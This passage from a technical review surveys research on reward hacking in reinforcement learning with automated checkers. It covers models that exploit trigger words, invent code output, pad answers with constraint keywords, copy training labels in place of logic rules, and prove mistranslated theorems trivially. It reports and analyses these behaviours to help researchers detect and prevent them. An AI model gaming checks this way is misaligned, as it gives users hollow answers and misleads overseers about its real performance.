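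When the check accepted near-misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled as it did in the four-house puzzle. Tightening the tolerance from 100% to 10% raised final accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo.

The plateaus look higher than they should because the untrained models score poorly when they sample with full randomness. Sampling with less randomness raises the untrained Qwen's score from 20.6% to 53.3%, so a plateau at 64% to 69% probably reflects only a modest gain in arithmetic.

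### Why "Certainly" led to a plateau and "python" to collapse

With each of the last two flaws in the table, the check accepts every right answer, plus any answer that contains a particular word. A model could in principle add that word to its usual working and lose nothing, but the models instead adopted the whole style of answer in which the word normally appears.

When the word that triggered the flaw was "Certainly", the model opened with a phrase such as "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then did the sum as usual, mostly correctly. Once every answer began like this, every answer passed and the model stopped learning. The Qwen model trained this way could still find right answers. Given 16 attempts, it got at least one right on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after training with the correct check.

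With "python", the model wrote a short program and then made up its output, because it could not run code. In Egashira and colleagues' example, the right answer is 79.637 and the invented output is about −33.05. The reward reinforced this method, which almost never gives the right number, and the method replaced written working that had produced correct answers.

### Conditional advantage

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

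C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(yᵢ), summed over the answers yᵢ in S_t

S_t is the set of sampled answers that contain the trigger, |S_t| is the number of those answers, and A*(yᵢ) is the advantage that answer yᵢ would get if the trusted grader set the rewards. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question.

Suppose a model answers two questions four times each. On the first question, one answer is right, so that answer has a trusted advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. On the second, two answers are right, so each right answer has +1 and each wrong answer has −1. "Certainly" appears in the right answer to the first question and in one right and one wrong answer to the second, so its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1 − 1)/3 = +0.58. "Python" appears in one wrong answer to each question, so its conditional advantage is (−0.58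 − 1)/2 = −0.79.

Egashira and colleagues then tested whether this number, together with how often the trigger appears before training, predicts the outcome. They used three-word phrases, which gave a more consistent trend than single words. From 9,216 answers by the untrained model, they picked phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They trained OLMo once for each of 51 phrases, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one, using a check that accepted any answer containing the phrase. They describe four of the runs in detail:

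| Accepted phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce plateaus, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with the correct working they appeared in. Common phrases with a negative advantage caused collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model kept repeating the prompt's instructions and never answered. Rare phrases with a negative advantage mostly disappeared and did no harm.

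Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as a loss of accuracy that follows the product of the two quantities. The four runs don't fit that description and look more like a threshold effect. Their products are +0.033, +0.011, −0.017 and −0.008, and the two runs with negative products had the worst and the best final accuracy.

Why "let me verify" died out is less obvious, since the check accepted it every time. Egashira and colleagues point out that correct answers did not reinforce it. Before training, about 16% of OLMo's answers were right, nearly three times the share containing "let me verify" but only about 1.3 times the share containing "reason step by". Reinforcing right answers that lack a phrase makes the phrase rarer, and for "let me verify" this effect may have been strong enough to outweigh the reward for using it.

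The rule does not establish a frequency below which a harmful trigger is safe. All the phrases appeared in at least 5% of answers, and Egashira and colleagues also observed complete collapse with a check that initially accepted very few wrong answers.

The effect of the flaw also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the check accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models did not exploit the flaw and training was almost normal. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. Gupta and Joshi attribute the lack of harm at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage does not depend on how often the check errs. Average rewards explain the result better. A wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.5 on average, so ordinary answers earn more once over half of them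 are right. If the trigger always works, ordinary answers can never earn more on average than answers containing "python".

### A stricter check that trained a worse model

The near-miss check accepted answers within a band on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues also tested half bands, which accepted the right answer and near misses either only above it or only below it. For the sum 79.637 and a tolerance of 10%, the full band runs from 71.67 to 87.60 and the upper half from 79.637 to 87.60. A half band accepts fewer wrong answers at the start and still accepts every right one, so it has a lower error rate and a higher Youden's index. Yet it trained worse models, especially for OLMo, where a plateau could turn into a collapse.

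Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided band pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. If a model makes small slips in both directions, its safest target under the full band is the right answer, which lies in the middle. If the checker accepts only the upper half, a model aiming for the right answer, 79.637, fails whenever it slips downwards, so its safest target is about 83.6.

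Choosing the check with the lowest error rate is therefore a poor rule unless the checks being compared make the same kind of error. When the errors were random, OLMo still reached 87.4% with a check that accepted half of all wrong answers. Two other experiments from 2026 help explain what matters besides the error rate.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, held the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many questions shared the same error. They trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a check that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per question. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of what the check accepted. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one question. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64, the share averaged 16.0% across ten runs, with a range of 2% to 56%, and true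 accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

The questions share the model's parameters, so when the check accepts a wrong answer on one question, that answer becomes more likely on every question, and when the check rejects it, it becomes less likely. Giving every question its own parameters removed the pattern. Li and colleagues also compared repairs that removed equal numbers of errors from the check, and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. The words in Egashira and colleagues' experiments passed the check on every question, so no question made them less likely.

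Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, propose replacing the error rate with selection error, the probability that a check gives the higher score to the worse of two answers, with a tie counted as half. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features that mattered. An exact program scored every explanation alongside seven kinds of flawed check.

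One flawed check used an outdated version of the access rules. Its scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end, but it usually ranked explanations correctly and did no measurable harm. Another gave credit whenever the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. It ranked the worse explanation higher about 21% of the time. The model learned to include irrelevant features, in one case naming eight when only three mattered. The model's score under the flawed check reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

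In their first set of runs, the damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that still gave a signal. At the same value of this product, overly generous checks did 2.3 times as much damage as overly strict ones. A second implementation reproduced the direction of this difference but not the size of the damage. The greater harm from generous checks agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that systematic acceptances are worse than systematic rejections.

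Measuring conditional advantage or selection error requires knowing which answers are better. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no analysis of the training record alone can reveal this. The loop would produce the same answers, rewards and updates whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong.

### Alternating with a trusted grader

Egashira and colleagues tested a remedy in which a trusted grader replaces the flawed check at regular intervals. Using the trusted grader on one step in ten turned a plateau caused by the flaw into something close to a delay, but only slowed a collapse. Preventing the collapse required using the trusted grader on every second step.

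In most cases the model kept using the trigger, and by the end of training the flawed check accepted nearly every wrong answer. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once every answer contains the trigger, the model learns only from the trusted steps. The flawed check is also useless for measuring the finished model, because it accepts nearly everything.

The difference between one step in ten and one in two probably comes from how often the model still produces right answers between trusted steps. After a plateau, most groups of four still contain a right answer for the trusted grader to reward. After the "python" collapse, five attempts produced a right answer on only 2.2% of questions for Qwen and 8.4% for OLMo. As in the four-house puzzle, a trusted grader can hardly restart learning when right answers are this rare.

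The way trusted grades enter the update matters as much as their number. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the flawed reward came from a learned estimate of correctness and half from agreeing with the suggestion. With this reward alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 32%, and the model copied the suggestion almost every time.

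Replacing the flawed reward with the true grade on a random 5% of answers left accuracy at 32%, and replacing it on 20% raised accuracy only to 45%. For example, if the flawed reward is 0.6 for a copied wrong answer and 0.45 for a right answer the model worked out itself, replacing 5% changes the average rewards to 0.57 and 0.48, so copying still gets the higher reward.

Wang also tried a corrected reward:

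r′ = r + V(Y − r)/ρ

Here r is the flawed reward, Y is the true grade, ρ is the share of answers that get a true grade, and V is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. Dividing by ρ makes each true grade also count for the ungraded answers, so the average reward equals Y, which is 0 for the copied answer and 1 for the right one. With 5% of answers graded, this method and two refinements of it reached between 96.5% and 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.2% when every answer was graded. Training only on true grades for the same share of answers, weighted the same way, reached 97.5%. On this task, the flawed reward therefore sped up learning somewhat but added little or no final accuracy.

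Moya and colleagues also needed true grades for only some answers. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the check covered only the last two digits. After training with plain GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the check, but 2.2% were correct. They then graded a random quarter of the accepted answers and adjusted each update to make the wrong ones less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. This brought accuracy to 95.2%. Like Wang, they used a model of only about half a billion parameters and a task whose answers are easy to grade exactly.

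### Limits of a planted flaw

The main pattern held when Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The evidence for individual phrases is weaker because each was tested in a single run of at most 300 steps, and 18 of those runs stopped early.

The same flaw can affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that flaw had no effect on it. Accepting near-misses harmed it more than it harmed the base models. Accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%, probably because the model could already produce nearly correct answers and training did not reward improving them.

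Flaws can also interact. When the check both rejected English and accepted "Certainly", with the rejection taking priority, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using the trigger and suffered only a delay, while OLMo collapsed completely.

Egashira and colleagues chose triggers that a model could easily produce, and unplanted flaws may be harder to trigger. When their checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range, the models mostly failed to exploit the flaw, and it usually caused a delay. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied programming tests with natural gaps. They found that the gaps inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and that wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. In contrast, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language models used as checks were more accurate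 than fixed rules on a set of existing answers, but that models in training learned to exploit these checks.

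## Writing instructions with countable constraints

Suppose a user asks how to restart a boiler after a power cut, and wants two paragraphs, no commas, and the words "valve" and "pressure". A short script can count the paragraphs and search for commas and the two words, but it cannot check whether the instructions would get the heating back on. The check has this flaw even if nobody put it there deliberately, because the script covers only the countable part of the request.

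### From counting scripts to rewards

The best-known test of this skill is IFEval, released in 2023. Each request includes up to three constraints, drawn from 25 types such as minimum word counts, forbidden words, numbers of paragraphs and fixed closing phrases. A few lines of Python check each type. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to these 25 types. They built IFBench, which attaches 58 new types of constraint to 300 requests from real users. One type requires two statements for every question, and another limits how often any word may appear. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on IFBench.

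The same kind of script can supply rewards for training. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from the Tulu 3 training data and appended several constraints to each, using the IFEval types and 29 new ones that do not overlap with IFBench. GRPO then sampled 16 responses per request, with the reward

R = Σ wᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is a weight. With equal weights that add up to 1, R is the share of constraints met. As in Tulu 3, a response that ignores the request can earn full reward.

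The scripts are reliable within their narrow scope. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write scripts for about 1,000 constraints and found that 96.3% of the scripts were accurate. Language models are less reliable when they check the constraints themselves. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared ways of picking the better of two responses when the worse one broke a length, format or keyword constraint. Generated code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B in 31.5%. A response that fails a script has therefore usually broken a rule the user set. Wrong acceptances are systematic, because a model can learn to produce text that satisfies the rules but has no substance.

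### Higher scores and emptier answers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had already gone through DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table gives its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general requests:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
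|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Scripts only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Scripts and a preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on scripts alone improved the model's constraint following, even for constraint types absent from its training, but lowered its AlpacaEval score by more than a third. In one example, the task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and five keywords, including "shoulder" and "interview". An overtrained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never worked out a price.

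Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated this kind of training in five set-ups, with Qwen3 and Tulu 3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of IFBench requests with all constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.3 points even on requests where the model had already met the constraints before training. In one such request, the user wanted an explanation of some code that used no word more than five times. The untrained model passed with a sound explanation, while the trained model passed with a response consisting only of the word "config".

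Many constraints are easier to keep in a short text. Avoiding repeated words, for example, is difficult over three paragraphs but trivial in a one-word response. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Yoon and colleagues found that quality dropped most on constraints about individual words, where constraint following also improved most. The score on these constraints rose from 7.0 to 48.1 in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, and some of that gain may therefore come from shorter, emptier text. If a minimum length rules out short answers, a model can still satisfy the scripts by repeating itself, as in the flower shop example.

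Larger models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared frontier models on IFBench and found that those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one question with a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which the judges rated 2.00 but IFBench counts as a success.

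### Adding a preference score

To counter the empty answers, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on human preferences. If V is the reward from the scripts and S the reward model's score, the final reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. With this reward, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the gain on IFBench fell to 4.5 points, from 19.1 with scripts alone. The mixed run also differed in length (1,100 steps) and in responses per request (8), so the preference score may not explain the whole gap. The AlpacaEval recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reward model and the AlpacaEval judge both measure general preference.

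### An intent check that can overrule the scripts

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, require a response to pass two checks:

R = V_T ∧ V_H

The symbol ∧ means "and", so R is 1 only if both parts are 1. V_H checks the stated constraints. Scripts test the countable ones, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the others, such as tone. V_T checks intent. A language model reads the request without its countable constraints and judges whether the response does what the user wanted. Any missing part, gap in logic, poor fit with the type of request, or harmful content sets V_T to 0.

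Guo and colleagues measured empty answers separately, using what they call trip wires, which are requests that invite a shortcut, such as asking for a blog title in double angle brackets "like <<title>>". A program checks the responses for four patterns: copied placeholders, list entries without content, trivial repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of these requests whose response shows at least one pattern. The trip wires never affect the reward, so training cannot teach the model to avoid the four patterns while giving answers that are just as empty.

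The intent check lowered the hack rate from 14.5% to 7.6%. When scripts alone set the reward, the rate reached up to 65.7%, and GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model did not prevent high rates. Without the intent check, IFEval accuracy reached 90.0%, compared with 87.4% for the best model trained with it. A developer choosing between these models by IFEval score would pick the one that takes more shortcuts. The trip wires miss any empty answer that matches none of the four patterns.

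With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, and its average over 12 general tests hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced shortcuts nearly as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the model on its own accepted answers did not help, and it scored 72.1% on IFEval. The model produced an acceptable answer to only 40% of the requests, even with 64 attempts at each.

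Peng and colleagues also combined scripts with a model judge, but averaged the two verdicts instead of requiring both. The judge covered constraints on style and content, so text that passed the scripts but had no substance could lose half the reward. A Tulu 3 model that had not yet gone through DPO rose from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval. Constraint training therefore does not have to lower general quality, although this model's low starting score on AlpacaEval left it much room to improve. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 16.6 to 15.5 on AlpacaEval.

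### Comparing responses with an earlier version of the model

Yoon and colleagues look for ignored requests without a second judge. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and the scripts measure it. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, and the usual reward leaves it out. To estimate it, Yoon and colleagues use the model as it was before reinforcement learning, π, and calculate the average log-likelihood per token:

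ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A value near zero means the text is a predictable answer to x under the earlier model. A reply such as "config" gets a very low value.

They first applied this measure to OLMo 3, for which the Allen Institute has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints, gave worse answers and wrote text with a lower likelihood given the request alone. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so this comparison cannot establish that constraint rewards caused the decline. The five controlled set-ups, which trained only on constraints, provide much stronger evidence that they did.

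Adding the likelihood directly to the reward creates a new problem, because repetitive text is very predictable. The smallest Qwen3 model responded to such a bonus with answers averaging 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Yoon and colleagues therefore reward a range of likelihoods. Before training, they have the earlier model answer each request once with the constraints and once without them, and measure the likelihood of both answers given the request alone. The first gives the lower bound ℓ₀ and the second the upper bound ℓ₁. The reward is then

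- the script reward alone if ℓ(y) < ℓ₀
- the script reward plus 0.1, provided at least one constraint is met, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ(y) ≤ ℓ₁
- 0 if ℓ(y) > ℓ₁

GRPO's drift penalty already requires a copy of the earlier model, so the method needs no extra network and at most one more pass through that copy per response. Across the five set-ups, the method raised the share of requests with all constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.6. On requests where a model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under scripts alone. Most of the loss of quality therefore seems to come from the training and not from the constraints, although the two methods did not succeed on the same requests.

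Removing the lower bound cut the smallest model's quality to 2.16, about the same as with scripts alone, and removing the upper bound cut it to 3.51. With the drift penalty strong enough to restore quality, constraint following rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Yoon and colleagues also tried basing the 0.1 bonus on a language model's rating instead of the likelihood range. This produced better-rated answers in three of four comparisons, but lower constraint scores in all four. The language model used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation, which favoured this method on quality. The likelihood method also improved most scores on three tests that grade responses against written rubrics.

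### One request scored four ways

The boiler request has three constraints: two paragraphs, no commas, and the words "valve" and "pressure". The table gives the reward for four possible responses, assuming that the reward model and the intent check recognise a clear guide and that only the two guides fall within the likelihood range.

| Response | Scripts only | Preference score added | Intent check added | Likelihood range added |
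|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear guide that meets every constraint | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Clear guide with one comma | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.77 |
| "Valve" and "Pressure" as one-word paragraphs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Check the valve pressure." repeated in two paragraphs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two-word response passes every script but is useless to someone with a cold house. If responses are scored only by the scripts, it ties with the best guide and ranks above the guide with a stray comma.

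Under GRPO, the effect of each remedy depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose a group of eight consists of one guide that meets every constraint, three guides with a comma and four copies of the two-word response. If only scripts grade them, each two-word response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each guide with a comma gets −1.29, so training pushes the model away from useful text.

The preference score reverses this, giving −0.99 to the two-word response and +0.86 to the guides with a comma. Rewarding the model for breaking a rule may be one reason constraint following improved so little in Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed run. The intent check gives +2.65 to the complete guide and −0.38 to all the others. If the group had contained no complete guide, every reward would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing. Guo and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding requests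 that a 32-billion-parameter model never answered acceptably in eight attempts.

With the likelihood range, the two-word response still gets +0.59, because it keeps its full script reward and most of the group does worse. The method works better once good answers that pass the check are common. If four of the eight responses are complete guides and four are the two-word response, each guide gets a reward of 1.1 and each two-word response gets 1.0. GRPO's standardisation turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. This probably explains why Yoon and colleagues preserved quality with every bonus they tried, from 0.001 to 1.

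None of the remedies guarantees a correct guide. A fluent explanation that gives the wrong direction for turning the valve could fall within the likelihood range and score 1.1. The reward model or the intent check would detect the error only if it were accurate enough on boilers.

### Constraint training and mathematics

Constraint training can also affect tasks that its scripts don't check. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on either constraints or mathematics. They sampled 32 answers to each of a fixed set of mathematics problems before and after training. The share of problems that received no right answer was 20.3% before training, 11.7% after mathematics training and 64.1% after constraint training.

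Much of the change was in how answers began. After mathematics training, the most likely first word on AIME problems was "To" or "Alright", which leads into step-by-step working, but after constraint training it was "Answer", followed by a guess. When Wei and colleagues forced the constraint-trained models to open with step-by-step working, they answered more problems correctly, so training had not erased the ability. The models also wrote emptier answers to instruction-following requests. The share that another language model judged to be shortcuts rose from 4.5% to 40.1%, and 73.5% of the passing answers that Wei and colleagues audited at the end were shortcuts.

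Training on one skill and then the other did not solve the problem. When mathematics training followed constraint training, 47.7% of the problems had only right answers after 20 steps and 50.8% had only wrong ones. Only 1.6% had the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs in order to learn, so training had almost stopped with half the problems unsolved. In the reverse order, constraint training undid much of the gain in mathematics. The strongest drift penalty tested preserved most of that gain but gave the smallest improvement in constraint following.

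Other experiments found much less harm. On GSM8K, Pyatkin and colleagues' Tulu 3 model lost only 1.1 points, and Peng and colleagues' model gained 4.6. Guo and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models held steady, although their Llama model lost 4.4. All these models had already learned to answer questions before constraint training began, which may have made their step-by-step working harder to disrupt. Having a judge in the reward cannot fully explain the smaller losses, because Pyatkin and colleagues used only scripts. GSM8K is also much easier than AIME, and Wei and colleagues ran each training set-up only once.

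Preserving both skills is also not the same as using them together. Wei and colleagues tested separately trained versions of one model on MathIF, which adds writing constraints to mathematics problems:

| Training | Right answer | All constraints met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% |
| Constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |

Constraint training raised the share of responses that both met every constraint and had the right answer by more than mathematics training did. But responses that met every constraint were slightly less likely to have the right answer than responses overall (34% compared with 38%).

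## Logic tasks where an exact checker tests less than the task asks

A script that counts paragraphs ignores most of what the user asked for. A program that checks a logic puzzle can run the whole answer and calculate exactly what follows from it, but it may still test only part of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles that ask for a general rule, using a check that tests only whether the answer labels the given examples correctly.

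### A rule and a list that both pass

They used 1,000 puzzles from SLR-Bench, which *SLR* (2025) introduced. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to explain the difference by writing a short program in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The instructions call for a minimal rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes.

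In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer with the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. It could also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which only copies the labels from the question.

The check accepts both a correct general rule and a list of the eastbound trains. An answer passes if, combined with the facts about the trains, it implies "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. A list passes because Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so the list doesn't need to rule out the westbound trains. Comparing answers with a stored rule would not work well either, because a correct rule can state its conditions in any order and use any variable names.

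Helff and colleagues found lists in two forms. On one puzzle, GPT-5 mini stated that train0 to train9 go east. On another, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, which it identified by name. This answer has the form of a rule but still picks out the trains one by one. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also create pressure to conceal a shortcut. However, the instructions asked for a rule, so GPT-5 may only have been following the requested form.

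### Renaming the trains

To separate rules from lists, Helff and colleagues use a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. It needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden:

1. Run the answer on the original puzzle and record whether it passes.
2. Give every train and car a new name. In the example, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and their cars become c1 and c2. Keep the colours, the directions and which car belongs to which train.
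3. Run the same answer, unchanged, on the renamed puzzle.
4. Count the answer as a shortcut if it passes the first time and fails the second.

The red-car rule contains no train names. Prolog finds that t1 has c1 and that c1 is red, so t1 goes east. It finds no red car for t2, so the rule passes again. The list contains a fact about train0 but none about t1, so Prolog can no longer derive that t1 goes east, and the list fails.

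The puzzle asks for a pattern in the attributes, not the names, so failing the renamed puzzle is strong evidence of a shortcut. Passing it is weaker evidence of a good rule, because a model could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of properties and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after renaming but might generalise no better than a list of the trains. Testing it on new trains could expose the problem, although this test might also fail a reasonable rule that fits all the given trains but differs from the designer's.

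### Which models wrote lists

There are 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels, and every model answered each puzzle once. In the table, accuracy is the share of the hardest puzzles on which the answer passes after renaming. The pass rate also counts shortcuts, so it is the score the original check would give.

| Model | Accuracy, hardest level | Pass rate, hardest level | Shortcuts, all levels |
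|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 68% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 77% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 5% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7% | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The original check would rank GPT-5 nano first on the hardest puzzles, although the model found a rule only 3% of the time. It wrote lists for 184 of the 250 puzzles.

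Models took shortcuts mostly on the harder puzzles. Of the 500 shortcuts that Helff and colleagues counted across all models, only about 40 came from the easier half. GPT-5 nano took none at the easiest level, where it found the rule 99% of the time. Models seem to fall back on lists when they cannot find a rule.

GPT-5 mini wrote more lists with more reasoning effort, but it also found more rules. On the hardest puzzles, shortcuts made up none of its passing answers at low effort, about 24% at medium effort and 35% at high effort. A longer search gives the model more chances to find either kind of passing answer.

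### Training with each check

These counts come from finished models. To see whether training with the check can lead a model to write lists, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with the Allen Institute's usual RLVR set-up. One copy got its rewards from the original check and the other from the check on renamed puzzles. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and they scored the answers with both checks throughout.

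In the run with the original check, the score from that check and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The original check's score then kept climbing while the score after renaming levelled off. By step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. If each answer earned either 10 points or 0, as in Tulu 3, about 35% of the answers were shortcuts by then. In the other run, the gap stayed close to zero. This repair only requires renaming the objects and running the answer again, which takes far less work than bringing in a trusted grader.

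The true score stalled, whereas it collapsed in the arithmetic experiment, where the check accepted any answer containing "python". GRPO may explain the difference. On easy puzzles, where the model finds the rule every time, all answers pass, so nothing pushes it towards a list. On a hard puzzle where seven attempts at a rule fail and one list passes, GRPO strongly reinforces the list. That would strengthen lists mainly on puzzles the model could not solve anyway, which also fits the pattern in the finished models.

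### How much RLVR explains

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with RLVR, but their counts only partly support this. OLMo 3 7B and 32B both went through RLVR and wrote no lists. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had a longer run of the same training, wrote 13 lists in 1,000 answers. This supports the claim, but the effect is small. GPT-5 nano produced almost three quarters of all the shortcuts.

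The comparison between model families also rests on uncertain labels. Helff and colleagues mark the training methods of all the GPT models as presumed. They class Mistral's Ministral 3 models as reasoning models without RLVR. But *Ministral 3* (2026) describes separate instruct and reasoning versions, and Mistral trained the reasoning versions with GRPO on questions in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using the recipe in *Magistral* (2025), which rewards correctness as well as format. Helff and colleagues do not specify which version they tested. If they used the reasoning versions, these are more RLVR-trained models that wrote no lists. If they used the instruct versions, the comparison contains no reasoning models without RLVR, and long reasoning could explain the difference as well as RLVR could. Whichever version they tested, only 47% to 61% of the Ministral answers were valid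 Prolog, which left fewer chances for any kind of answer to pass.

The two training runs are better evidence, because only the check differed. They show that training with a check on labels can lead a model to write lists. It is still unknown whether OpenAI's models learned the habit in the same way. Helff and colleagues trained a fairly small model once with each check, on one benchmark, and they leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

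### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof seems to leave less room for shortcuts, because Lean checks every step and nobody can pass by listing examples if the theorem covers infinitely many cases. But Lean checks the proof only against the formal statement, which someone first has to translate from ordinary language. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines what goes wrong in that translation.

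One example, from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an endless repeating word made of the letters a and b. Its minimal period N is the smallest number of places it can be shifted to give the same word again. The task is to prove that if N is greater than 2ⁿ, at least n shorter words appear in the endless word in a certain way.

An early version of the benchmark CombiBench expressed "minimal" by stating that no number smaller than N is a period of the word. But zero counts as a period in Lean, because shifting any word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. Contradictory assumptions imply anything. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model's proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines and then concludes whatever the theorem claims, without any argument about the shorter words. Lean correctly accepts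 this proof. Requiring that no number strictly between zero and N is a period fixes the problem, and the benchmark has since corrected the statement.

Other translations are weaker than the original without being empty. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases where equality holds. Some versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, keep only the inequality. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

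Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults on a large scale by writing programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. The scans raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 statements in all, and the researchers could prove the fault mechanically for 398 of them. These counts are not error rates, because many versions share the same problems and many warnings are harmless. *ReForm* (2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems.

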